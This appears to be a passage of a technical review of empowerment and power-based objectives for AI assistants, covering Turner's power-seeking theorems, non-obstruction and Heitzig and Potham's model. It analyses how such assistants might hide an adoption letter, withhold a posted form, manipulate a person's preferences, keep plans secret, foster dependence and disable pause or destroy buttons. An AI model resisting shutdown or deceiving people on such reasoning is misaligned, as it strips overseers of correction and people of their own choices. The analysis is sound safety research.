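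Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment without simulating futures. They train one network to score how likely a future state is given the present state and the actions of both the person and the assistant. A second network scores the same state without the person's action as an input. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the person's action changed the likelihood of the state that followed. If a state has probability 0.8 when the action is given and 0.4 when it is not, the difference is 1 bit. The assistant receives these differences as its reward.

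They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate other behaviour played the human, and the scores are the rewards it earned with each assistant.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |

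In Cramped Room, both established methods did worse than an assistant that acted at random, so effective empowerment's large lead over them there is weaker evidence than it seems. Compared with the random assistant, effective empowerment raised the reward by about 32% in Cramped Room, 40% in Coordination Ring and 21% in Asymmetric Advantages. These gains are still substantial for an assistant that never learned what the dishes were worth.

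Increasing a person's influence can differ from helping them make progress. In Coordination Ring, the assistant had a habit of waiting for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, although a second pot was nearly full. This made the human's choice of pot matter more, but filling the second pot would presumably have produced a soup sooner.

Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people. The assistant has to observe the person's actions, which is easier in a game than in a home. The researchers warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might increase its estimate without helping anyone.

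### Language-model assistants

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues use an upper bound on effective empowerment to justify an assistant that completes only predictable code. If $x$ is the next piece of text the person would write and $f$ is the later text, then

$$I(x; f) = H(x) - H(x \mid f) \leq H(x),$$

where everything is conditional on the text so far. If a language model finds the next piece easy to predict, $H(x)$ is small, so the person would have had little influence by writing it. The assistant can therefore write it for them at little cost to their influence.

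In their formal model, people and assistants only add text, so the later program contains every earlier piece. Anyone who reads it knows what $x$ was, so $H(x \mid f)$ is zero and the bound becomes an equality. Effective empowerment then equals the entropy of the person's next action, the quantity that Franzmeyer and colleagues call immediate choice.

Channel-capacity empowerment counts differences in a program's text that don't change what the program does. A choice among 16 equally likely variable names carries 4 bits, while a choice between two equally likely algorithms carries 1 bit, even if only one of the algorithms is fast enough to be useful. A measure based on goals, such as passing a set of tests, would give the names no weight.

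Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. For the simulated tests, they set the threshold for a completion's likelihood at about 80%. A larger model, which had also written the training solutions, played the programmer on 554 new problems. The abstract reports that the programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher than with assistants trained to produce completions without this threshold. The assistants had learned to predict the same programmer they later helped, but success rates also improved when a different model played the programmer.

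To compare assistants, they used a score that resembles the achievability of a single goal. A program that fails its tests scores 0, and one that passes scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \;+\; 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}},$$

where a token is a short piece of text. A programmer who succeeds after reading 200 tokens of suggestions and writing 300 tokens scores 0.84. The assistant maximises no such score in training, but its designers needed a goal to tell whether it had helped.

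They also ran a double-blind study with 18 programmers. For this study, they lowered the threshold to about 6%, which people in a pilot study had tended to prefer. The comparison was an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens.

| Result | Trained assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
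| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be chance. The other differences favour the trained assistant, but they measure what people liked and kept, not whether they solved more problems. People accepted about 17 suggestions each from the trained assistant and about 21 from the untrained one, so the preference may partly reflect fewer and shorter interruptions. A model trained in some other way to make equally short and infrequent suggestions would be a better comparison.

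Ellis and colleagues also cite *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, which found that effective empowerment was highly correlated with language models' performance on web tasks. The paper measured the models' own influence on their surroundings, so a model with a high score may be good at completing tasks without enabling the user to do more.

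## How the choice of goals changes the result

A goal-based measure ranks the two taxis sensibly because it counts how often passengers get where they wanted to go. But somebody has to choose the goals, and small changes to the list can reverse the result. With ten equally weighted goals, the hallway scored 0.2 and the paint 0.8. With only three (seeing the doctor, visiting the friend and painting the wall), the hallway scores 2/3 and the paint 1/3, although nothing in the house has changed.

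If the shades have a total weight of $w$, however it is divided among them, the paint scores $w$ and the hallway scores $1 - w$, so the paint scores higher only if $w$ is more than 0.5. For the error-prone person with $\beta = 2$, who succeeds with probability 0.51 at picking a shade and 0.88 at picking a destination, $w$ must be more than about 0.63.

A designer can make eight shades of paint count as one goal by merging them or by splitting one goal's weight among them, but only splitting the weight protects someone who cares about the shade. If the designer merges them into "a freshly painted wall", any tin achieves the goal, so a robot could throw away seven tins without lowering the score. If the designer keeps eight goals and gives each a weight of 1/24, throwing away seven tins lowers the score by 0.29.

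### Splitting goals and broadening them

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that having to specify a set of goals can lead to distortion, through honest mistakes or manipulation. They say this is because some goals come in many more variants than others, and some are much broader. The table shows how much the choice of goals matters for the two chores. In the table, every goal on a list has the same weight, and the person makes no mistakes.

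| Goals on the list | Hallway | Paint |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, friend, eight shades | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Doctor, friend, painted wall | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Doctor at any of ten times, friend, eight shades | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Every possible set of the ten original outcomes | 0.75 | 0.997 |

In the third row, the person could want an appointment at any of ten times, and the list counts each time as a separate goal. So a designer who works with calendars and one who works with paint could get opposite rankings from the same house.

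The last row includes 1,023 goals, such as "see the doctor or have a mauve wall". A person can achieve a goal if at least one of its outcomes is open to them. The hallway still scores lower, but the ratio falls from 4:1 to about 4:3, because most of the goals are now so broad that either chore makes them achievable.

Broad goals cause another problem, because a person achieves a goal by reaching any state it includes. If "getting medical help" includes both having an examination and hearing a recorded message about flu, a robot that keeps the telephone working gets full credit for the goal, even if a blocked hallway keeps the person from getting to an examination.

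Very broad goals do little to distinguish between chores. Suppose the list also contains 90 goals that the person can achieve whichever chore the robot does. On the logarithmic score, the gap between the hallway and the paint shrinks from 2 bits to 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but a robot that weighs this score against a task reward will now treat the choice as unimportant.

### Goals that come from the world model

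POWER gives every state its own random reward instead of using a hand-written list of goals. In one version, the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues call this the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it assumes as little as possible about the rewards once the states are fixed. The states come from the AI's model of the world.

Suppose a robot used to arrange furniture, so its model records which of five chairs a visitor uses at the doctor's and which of five at the friend's. The hallway then leads to ten outcomes instead of two, which raises its POWER from 0.67 to 0.91. The paint still leads to eight outcomes and its POWER stays at 0.89, so the hallway now ranks above it. The designer could make rewards depend only on the place and not on the chair, but would then be deciding which differences people care about.

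A detailed model also produces many goals that nobody holds. For example, five books can stand on a shelf in 120 orders. A robot could bring someone either a stepladder for rearranging the books or a walking stick for getting to the doctor, a friend's house and the shop. The stepladder adds 119 goals, one for each order the books aren't already in, while the stick adds three.

Some goals would do harm if achieved. Suppose someone could use the rat poison in their garage to kill the rats or any of four neighbourhood cats. If they replaced the poison with a trap that only catches rats, they could still achieve the one goal they are likely to have, but not the four that almost nobody has. If the measure gives all five goals equal weight, it ranks the poison above the trap.

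The coverage condition does not require harmful goals, because a single goal containing every state would satisfy it. But a list with one goal per state does include them. Removing them requires judging which goals are harmful, and the measure was meant to avoid such judgements by ignoring what goals mean.

### Hidden weights

When goals are reward functions, their scales act as a second set of weights. Suppose one goal has rewards from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, and both have a weight of 0.5. Losing 1% of what is attainable on the second then counts as much as losing everything on the first. Only the product of scale and weight matters, as with weights and stakes in Kreps's formula. AUP divides by the total attainable value, but this doesn't help because it cancels only a scale factor that all the goals share, not differences in scale between them.

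Rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1 replaces one set of weights with another. Someone might rate a mauve wall at 1 and every other outcome at 0.99. After rescaling, their slight preference for mauve counts as much as a patient's need for a doctor. Heitzig and Potham argue that measuring achievability from 0 to 1 prevents a goal with unlimited rewards from dominating the others. It does so by treating success at every goal as equally valuable.

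Discounting adds another hidden weight, which favours goals that people can achieve quickly. Suppose that each visit takes 30 steps and painting the wall takes 2, and that the painted wall is a single goal with a weight of 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hallway scores 0.49 and the paint 0.33. With 0.9, the hallway scores 0.03 and the paint 0.27. The ranking switches at about 0.976. A designer who has prevented the eight shades from dominating could therefore still rank the paint first by choosing a discount factor below that.

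### Small samples and changing lists

If the list is too long to evaluate in full, the AI can estimate the score from a random sample. The AUP gridworlds used 30 random goals. With 30 draws, the probability of missing a goal with a weight of 1% is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. Reducing this probability below 5% takes 299 draws. If the goal is drawn once in 30, it gets a weight of 3.3% in the estimate, more than three times its true weight.

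The errors average out over many samples, but an assistant that draws one sample and keeps it will stay wrong in the same direction. A few draws were enough in the AUP tests, where the side effect probably made a large share of all goals unachievable. A few draws are much less likely to protect one rare and important goal, such as getting to a hospital.

The list of weighted goals can also change while the robot is using it. Suppose a person wants to see the doctor, with weight 0.9, and to paint the wall, with weight 0.1. The paint is within reach, but a blocked hallway keeps the person from getting to the doctor, so the score is 0.1. Clearing the hallway would raise it to 1. But if the robot showed the person enough paint catalogues to reverse the two weights, the score would rise to 0.9 with the hallway still blocked. If clearing the hallway were difficult, the robot might show the catalogues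 instead.

Scoring every future state with today's weights removes this incentive, because the blocked hallway still scores 0.1 after the person changes their mind. However, the robot would also ignore changes of mind that it did nothing to cause.

An AI that can revise its model of the world could increase a person's measured power without influencing the person. If the model goes from distinguishing 8 shades of paint to distinguishing 80, the person's power over the paint rises by 3.3 bits, even though nothing in the house has changed. Heitzig and Potham mention a related difficulty, that a model used for making decisions will sometimes have to predict events that its own predictions influence. They suggest counterfactual queries about what would happen if a prediction had no such influence. This might make the predictions more honest, but it would not determine how many shades to count.

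### One goal per state or per path

To avoid a separate list, Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals from the world model by a fixed rule. In their simplest version, every state is a goal. If each state can arise from only one history, individual power then has a recursive formula:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')}.$$

Here $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a person in state $s$ who tries to reach $s'$ next will succeed. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. The AI can work backwards from the final states without adding up goals separately, which saves a great deal of computation.

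The rule makes it harder for a designer to favour particular goals, but it can count events as options even when the person has no say in them. Suppose that delay doesn't matter and that a hospital routine takes a patient through ten further states without any choice. Counting the present state, the patient attains 11 goals and has 3.46 bits of power. Someone who can choose among eight final outcomes has 9 goals and 3.17 bits. Discounting can give the person with a choice the higher score. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 2$, the patient has 2.2 bits and the other person has 2.9.

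In models where several histories can lead to the same state, the formula treats each possible future path as a goal. Two corridors to the same doctor then count as two goals. On an open grid, a square five steps east and five steps north has 252 shortest routes, and each counts as a goal. Few people would value the other 251 routes as much as they value arriving, although some care how they get there.

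Both versions assume that the distinctions in the AI's model roughly match the differences people care about, so neither solves the problems with the chairs, the order of the books or the eight shades of paint.

### Goals drawn from data about people

Heitzig and Potham expect goals to be easier to get from language models if each goal is just a set of states, because the models already represent states of the world and common human aims. A list of goals from a language model would leave out most arrangements of five books but would probably include getting to a doctor.

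The method still needs a rule for repeated answers. Suppose a language model, asked for 100 things a person might want, gives 30 versions of seeing a doctor and 5 shades of paint. If every answer counts as a separate goal, seeing a doctor gets six times the weight of paint. Combining the doctor answers into one goal but keeping the shades separate gives paint five times the weight of seeing a doctor. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom gives equal weight to every goal on the list, so their measure depends on how the designer removes duplicates.

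Counting every answer avoids that decision, but it assumes that goals people mention more often should get more weight. People may write more about decorating than about being able to breathe, because breathing rarely becomes a problem. Asking people how much each goal matters would help, but they would have to compare very different goals. Averaging over many people could also give almost no weight to a goal that matters a great deal to one person.

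### Learning the weights by observation

An assistant can instead adjust the weights as it gets to know someone. Suppose it starts with weights of 0.5 on both the doctor and a painted wall, and the person heads towards what they want with probability 0.88. If they head towards the doctor once, Bayes' rule raises the doctor's weight to 0.88. After three such observations, the weight is 0.998, so the assistant has almost no reason to keep the paint within reach.

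This is close to working out what the person wants and helping with that. Heitzig and Potham propose controlling how close it is by adjusting how quickly the assistant learns and forgets. For example, at the start of each day, the assistant could reset each weight to nine-tenths of its learned value plus one-tenth of its original value. The painted wall would then have a weight of at least 0.05 after each reset, whatever the assistant had observed.

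The method depends on the assistant knowing what the person was able to do. If the hallway is blocked, the person can't visit the doctor however much they want to. An assistant that overlooks the obstacle will conclude that they don't care about the doctor, give the visit less weight and have less reason to clear the hallway. An assistant that knows about the obstacle will correctly infer nothing from their staying at home.

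### The worst case

Judging each state by its least achievable goal removes the need for weights. Splitting a goal into identical copies doesn't change a state's score, because each copy is as achievable as the original. But the score is often zero in every state, as in the hallway and paint examples.

In a less extreme version, the designer considers a range of possible weights and judges each chore by its lowest score in that range. Suppose the designer is confident only that the two visits together deserve a weight between 0.3 and 0.9. The hallway's lowest score is 0.3, when the visits have the least weight, and the paint's is 0.1, when the visits have the most, so the hallway ranks higher.

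In this example, the method gives the same result as using the midpoint of the range. If the visits' weight lies between $a$ and $b$, the hallway's lowest score is $a$ and the paint's is $1 - b$. The hallway wins if $a + b$ is greater than 1, that is, if the midpoint is above 0.5. Minimising the maximum regret, the most by which the other chore could turn out better, gives the same answer. A designer who is reluctant to choose a weight therefore still has to choose its limits, which determine the winning chore just as a single weight would.

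### Rankings that don't need weights

Some rankings hold whatever the weights are. If every goal is at least as achievable from state $A$ as from state $B$, then

$$M(A) - M(B) = \sum_g w_g \big[V_g(A) - V_g(B)\big] \geq 0,$$

because no term in the sum can be negative. In this case $A$ *dominates* $B$. The reverse is also true: if $A$ scores at least as high under every possible weighting, it must do so when all the weight is on a single goal, so every goal must be at least as achievable from $A$.

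Most of the problems above don't affect dominance, because splitting a goal into copies, changing the weights or changing the scale of a reward function can't reverse the sign of any term. Heitzig and Potham's logarithmic score agrees with dominance for any $\zeta$, and so does the minimum. The dominance test is the same as Foster's effective freedom ranking if each goal represents one possible preference.

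The list of goals still matters, because adding one goal can break a tie in favour of $B$ and end the dominance. Compared with doing nothing, clearing the hallway makes both visits possible and seems to make no goal harder to achieve. But if the person has a toddler whom the boxes keep away from the stairs, clearing the hallway makes it harder to keep the toddler off them, and neither state dominates.

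More often, the test leaves a pair unranked because each option helps with something different, as with the hallway and the paint. Suppose that in each of two states, every goal independently has a 50% chance of being achievable. With 10 goals, one state dominates the other in about 11% of cases. With 30 goals, this falls to about one in 2,800.

Real goals are not independent. Better health helps with most of them, so dominance should be more common than these figures suggest. Still, the test is better for rejecting plainly harmful actions than for choosing between two helpful ones. An assistant can use it to rule out locking a door for no reason, but not to decide which chore to do first.

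### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner applied the dominance test to the decision to switch on an AI. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set,

$$V_g(\text{on}) \geq V_g(\text{off}).$$

Both sides measure how well the person would do if they pursued goal $g$ in their usual way, one with the AI running and the other without it. An AI that passes cannot reduce the person's average ability to achieve goals in the set, whatever weights the goals have.

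Suppose that without the AI a person could visit the doctor or the friend, but that the AI, once on, always takes them to the garden. It then obstructs anyone who would rather make either visit. Because an AI follows a single policy and may not know the person's goal, it can avoid obstructing a wide range of goals only by leaving the person a good deal of control over what happens. Turner uses this to explain why people would want an AI to accept correction, since they could then redirect it towards whichever goal they turned out to have.

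If the set includes all conceivable goals, the test, taken literally, rejects every AI, because one of those goals is that nobody ever switches on an AI. Turner leaves out silly goals like this one and allows for tiny losses. He presents non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from an AI, not as a rule that an AI could calculate and follow.

Even with a sensible set of goals, the test can reject good advice. Suppose someone doesn't yet know whether they want $P$ or $Q$, and their current plan would achieve 40% of what is possible for $P$ and 100% for $Q$. An AI could suggest a plan that achieves 95% for $P$ and 99% for $Q$. Most people in this position would want to hear the suggestion, but the test rejects it because it slightly obstructs $Q$.

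A similar problem arises when people are about to make a mistake. Suppose that the residents of a town, whatever their goal, will soon spend all its money on a stadium that nobody can later convert to another use. Without an AI, the goal of having a stadium has an achievability of 1, and every other goal has an achievability of 0.1. An AI could persuade the residents to wait, which would lower the figure for the stadium to 0.9 and raise the figure for every other goal to 0.8. The AI would fail the test because it made the stadium, the one goal the mistake served, less achievable.

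A tolerance helps in the first case. If the AI only has to preserve 98% of each goal's achievability, it can give the advice about $P$ and $Q$, though it still can't persuade the town to wait. But a tolerance allows the same 2% loss whether the goal is surviving an operation or having a mauve wall. Small losses can also build up. If people switch on 50 AIs one after another, and each preserves 98% of what was achievable before it, only about 36% of the original achievability remains.

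### Why most reward functions favour more options

If dominance rarely determines which of two states is better, one could instead ask which is better for most goals. Turner and colleagues prove several theorems of this kind about agents that choose the best policy for their reward function. The ranking of two states by POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions, so they needed a definition of "most" that didn't require choosing one distribution.

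The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. $A$ is at least as good as $B$ for "most" reward functions, in the technical sense used here, if every orbit contains at least as many members that strictly favour $A$ as strictly favour $B$.

Suppose someone can ask the robot for either chore and has a single favourite among the ten outcomes. Across the rearrangements, each outcome is the favourite equally often. The favourite is therefore one of the eight shades in 80% of the rearrangements, so the person should ask for the paint. This is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule again, with outcomes as the items and each rearrangement counting as one vote for a chore.

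The proof swaps the rewards of the two visits with those of two shades, say mauve and blue. If a visit was better than every shade before the swap, then mauve or blue is better than both visits after it. The swap therefore pairs each reward function that makes the hallway the better choice with a different one that makes the paint better, and no two share a partner. So the paint is the better choice under at least as many reward functions as the hallway. It can be better under many more, because reward functions that give the highest reward to one of the other six shades make the paint the better choice both before and after the swap.

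The method also works for distributions. Rearranging a distribution means exchanging which states get which random rewards. If all the rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, rearranging them changes nothing, so the orbit has just one member. A state that has at least as much POWER as another in most of the orbit must then have at least as much for the distribution itself, which agrees with the earlier formula $k/(k+1)$.

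### The symmetry the theorems need

For a swap to work, the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one that differs only in the names of its states. This requirement is weaker than dominance. If the robot's second chore had provided the paint and also cleared the hallway, every reward function would have ranked it at least as high as the first. When the second chore provides only options that resemble the visits in structure, a majority of reward functions rank it at least as high.

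With discounting, the copy must also match in timing. If reaching the tins takes two steps and either visit takes one, renaming the states doesn't turn one set of futures into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy. Their result that the action with more options leads to more POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options.

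The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states it ends up in matter. Turner and colleagues derive their best-known conclusion from this. If an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, then whichever of those states we pick, most reward functions favour ending up in a different one. A robot will therefore tend not to stay in the centre of a room for ever, though it may well pass through. It will tend to avoid being shut down at all, because it cannot leave that state once it enters.

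*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* guarantees only that shutdown is not favored by more rearrangements of a reward function than staying on, where a rearrangement assigns the same rewards to different states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a stronger result for a small example in which the agent can end up in a dead end or stay forever in any of three other states. For every reward function, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements make it optimal to avoid the dead end. If the four rewards all differ, the highest falls on the dead end in exactly a quarter of the rearrangements. With enough alternatives, the share that favors the dead end can become tiny. The paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

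Small irregularities can break the symmetry. If every route to the tins fails one time in a hundred and the routes to the visits never fail, there is no exact copy. The conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer proves it. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" cases to future work, along with agents that see only part of their surroundings or act less than optimally. They expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too.

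### Why "most" does not mean "probable"

The count treats every rearrangement of a goal equally, however unlikely anyone is to have it. If a person with chest pains wants above all to see a doctor, nine in ten rearrangements of that wish put something else first. In eight of those nine, the person needs a particular shade of paint as badly as they actually need the doctor. The count can therefore produce a real majority made up of reward functions that almost nobody has.

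Turner and colleagues note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that gives the AI no incentive to seek power harmfully. The count may be a reasonable starting point for an AI whose reward function is truly arbitrary, but there is usually better information about a person's goals.

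The vote also depends on how detailed the world model is. If the model includes the chairs at each destination, the favourite is on the hallway's side in 56% of rearrangements, so the majority switches to that side.

The state with the higher value under most reward functions can also have the lower average value. Suppose two of three reward functions assign 0.6 to state $A$ and 0.5 to state $B$, while the third assigns 0 to $A$ and 1 to $B$. $A$ has the higher value under two of the three, but its average is 0.40, compared with 0.67 for $B$. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which this happens, so that seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions.

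Even when most rearrangements of a reward function favor the larger menu in each pair, most may not rank all the menus by size. Suppose three menus contain three, two and one outcomes, with no outcome shared between them. The three-item menu beats the two-item menu in 60% of rearrangements, and the two-item menu beats the single item in 67%. But only a third of rearrangements rank all three menus in order of size, because some reward functions that favor the larger menu in one comparison don't favor it in the other.

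Philosophers have questioned how much we can learn about real AI from such theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the wider argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. He holds that this argument needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

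The theorems compare what is best for an agent under different reward functions, but they don't cover how the agent's choices affect anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when or why seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

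## How an assistant that maximises such a measure would behave

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern agents with goals of their own. An assistant that instead maximises a person's measured abilities can also have reasons to act in ways its designers didn't intend. Heitzig and Potham prove results about confirmation, commitments and off switches in models with one person and a few states. They also offer hypotheses, without formal analysis, about self-harm, deception and the robot's own power. Their only experiment, the gridworld with the locked door in the 2025 version, had no off switch, no second person and no choice the person couldn't reverse.

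Their robot cares about power over time. For one person, and with the remaining exponents in the objective set to 1, it tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{\gamma_r^{\,t}}{N_t}\right],$$

where $N_t$ is the person's effective number of goals after $t$ steps and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. Falling from two goals to one adds 0.5 to a term of this sum, while falling from nine to eight adds only 0.014. The robot chooses better actions more often, but not always, which Heitzig and Potham intend as protection against errors in the measure.

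### Choices that close options

Many of the choices people care about most leave them with fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Myers and colleagues describe such conflicts as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, since nobody wants assistants that keep families from having children. Their assistant adds up effective empowerment over all future states, so it would count the lost holiday options year after year.

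A sum over goals has the same problem, even when having a child is one of the goals. Suppose a couple can travel to any of eight places each year, and this year they can also adopt a child. If they adopt, only two places remain practical. They can achieve nine goals before the decision, three after adopting (the child and two places) and eight after deciding not to. The robot doesn't know what they want, so it treats the nine goals as equally likely.

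If the robot leaves the couple alone, this year's term in the sum is 1/9, or 0.111. Later terms average 0.148, because there is a one-in-nine chance that the couple adopts. If the robot hides the adoption agency's letter, every term is 1/8, or 0.125. Before discounting, hiding the letter raises this year's term by 0.014 and lowers each later term by an average of 0.023. The robot does better when the sum is smaller, so it does better by hiding the letter whenever $\gamma_r$ is above 0.375.

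The result depends on the list of goals. If the list also includes five things that only parents can do, such as teaching their child to swim, the couple can achieve eight goals after either decision, and the robot has no reason to interfere. But someone would have to think of those five goals, and a designer who listed more holiday destinations could reverse the result again.

One reply is to score only what the couple can do before they choose. With $\gamma_r = 0$, the robot compares 0.111 with 0.125 and leaves the letter where it is. However, it would also ignore losses that people would want it to prevent. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that gives weight to later power to hand someone a dangerous tool only if they will most probably not hurt themselves with it. This robot would withhold the tool for the same reason it would hide the letter, since an injury and a child both appear in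 the calculation as a smaller $N_t$. Changing the discount factor therefore weakens or strengthens both effects together.

Scoring the situation before the choice also does not specify when the choice happens. Suppose the couple has decided to adopt and asks the robot to post the form. If the robot looks only at the next state, it keeps the form, because they can still achieve at least eight goals if it does and only three if it posts it. To avoid this, the robot would have to commit, before they decide, to carrying out their decision.

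### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham build such a commitment into their model of irreversible commands. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and the interaction ends once it has done one of them. At each step, the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$. The robot commits in advance to act after $k$ answers that agree, which means the original order and $k-1$ confirmations. If the answers disagree, they start again. The achievability of what the person wants is then

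$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\right]},$$

where $\gamma$ is the person's discount factor. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the answers disagree. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot does best by asking once.

| Confirmations | Chance of the wrong action | Average steps | Achievability |
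|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The first question prevents most mistakes, and the delay from further questions outweighs the mistakes they would prevent. The robot obeys at once when the error rate is 1% and asks twice when it is 20%. It doesn't question someone who answers at random, because it would learn nothing from the answers.

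The exact number of times the robot asks for confirmation depends on small details of the model. The 2025 version used the same error rate and discount factor but left out the delay of the final, successful round, and its robot asked twice instead of once. The number doesn't depend on the stakes, because the model treats every goal alike, so the robot asks once before deleting a duplicate photograph and once before demolishing a house. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a person who has misunderstood which house is theirs will confirm the order however often the robot asks.

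The model partly assumes the robot's obedience. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey because the person could not otherwise attain the goal. But in the model, its commitment forces it to obey, and it considers only the person's power at the moment it commits. The 2025 version adds that a robot with $\gamma_r$ above 0 would ask more often, since delay keeps the person's later options open. Some of those questions would postpone a decision the person has already made instead of catching mistakes, much as the other robot did by keeping the adoption form.

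### Making commitments

A robot that maximises individual power also has a reason to tell people what it will do. In an example from the 2025 version, a person wants either A or B and can press one of two buttons. If the robot responds to the buttons but hasn't said what they do, the person has to guess, and with $\zeta = 2$ their effective number of goals is $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, and the person presses the right one 90% of the time, the effective number rises to $2 \times 0.9^2 = 1.62$.

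The robot could also ignore the buttons and always do A, which leaves the person with exactly one achievable goal. This scores higher than labelled buttons if the person would press the right button less than about 71% of the time. Suppose someone presses the right one 65% of the time and is equally likely to want A or B. They would get what they want 65% of the time with the buttons, but only 50% of the time if the robot always does A. Always doing A still scores higher, because the measure gives extra weight to goals the person can achieve reliably.

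Heitzig and Potham also prove a more general result about a perfectly rational person who is unsure what the robot will do. They show that knowing the robot's plan makes each goal at least as achievable in every state, and conclude that the robot never does worse by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. However, a better-informed person will also end up in different states. If knowing how the robot will help makes the couple more likely to adopt, their later scores fall, and a far-sighted robot could gain by keeping its plans secret. The proof rules this out only if the robot ignores later power.

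### Pause and destroy buttons

An off switch lets people stop an AI that is doing something wrong, so AI safety researchers ask whether an AI would leave the switch alone. Heitzig and Potham model a robot with a pause button, whose effect the person can undo, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. The robot can enable or disable each button.

Suppose a robot has a pause button and a destroy button. Apart from these buttons, the person has $y$ bits of power while the robot is running, and a smaller amount, $x$, while it is paused or after it is destroyed. Being able to use a button adds one bit. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ at each step and to destroy it with probability $q$. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. They expect it to leave the pause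 button enabled unless $p$, $q$ or the value of its help, $y - x$, is too large.

For a numerical example they choose $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$. They find that the robot leaves only the pause button enabled if $p$ is below about 1/11 and $q$ isn't negligible. But their calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective defined earlier in the paper requires 2 to the power of the number of bits. With the exponents $\xi$ and $\eta$ set to 1, the robot should prefer an enabled pause button to having both buttons disabled when

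$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma_r\,(2^{\,y-x} - 1)}.$$

In the example, this is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 11. The table gives the limit for more useful and less useful robots.

| The robot multiplies the person's effective number of goals by | It leaves the pause button enabled if the chance of a pause per step is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | any value |
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 32 | 3.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% |

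The correction strengthens the result about the destroy button. Even if the robot only doubles the person's effective number of goals, and the person never pauses it, the robot will enable the destroy button only if the chance of destruction is below about 1 in 600 per step.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that refusing to be paused or destroyed is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when this increases human power by their measure. But the robot estimates $y - x$ using its own model. If the model exaggerates how useful the robot is, the robot will disable the button because of the mistake that people would want to correct. The model also leaves out the main benefit of a pause, which is that people can repair the robot while it is off. And it treats $p$ as a fixed probability, so an attempt to pause the robot never counts as evidence that something is wrong.

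### Dependence on the assistant

Individual power includes everything the person can achieve with the robot's help. If they can have dinner only because the robot cooks it, dinner still counts in full. Heitzig and Potham's robot therefore has a reason to make itself useful, but not necessarily to teach anyone to cook.

Suppose a person can achieve ten goals if the robot does everything for them, but only two if it later breaks down. If the robot teaches the person instead, they can achieve seven goals with or without it. A robot that expects to work forever does everything, because ten goals are more than seven.

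Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may stop working at any step, at a rate $\delta$ greater than $1 - \gamma_r$. If the breakdown is permanent, the share of the discounted future that comes after it is

$$\frac{\gamma_r \delta}{1 - \gamma_r + \gamma_r \delta}.$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this share is about one half. The robot then teaches the person, because doing everything would now mean an average loss of 0.30 per step, compared with 0.14 for teaching. With $\delta = 0.001$, the share falls to 9%, and the robot goes back to doing everything.

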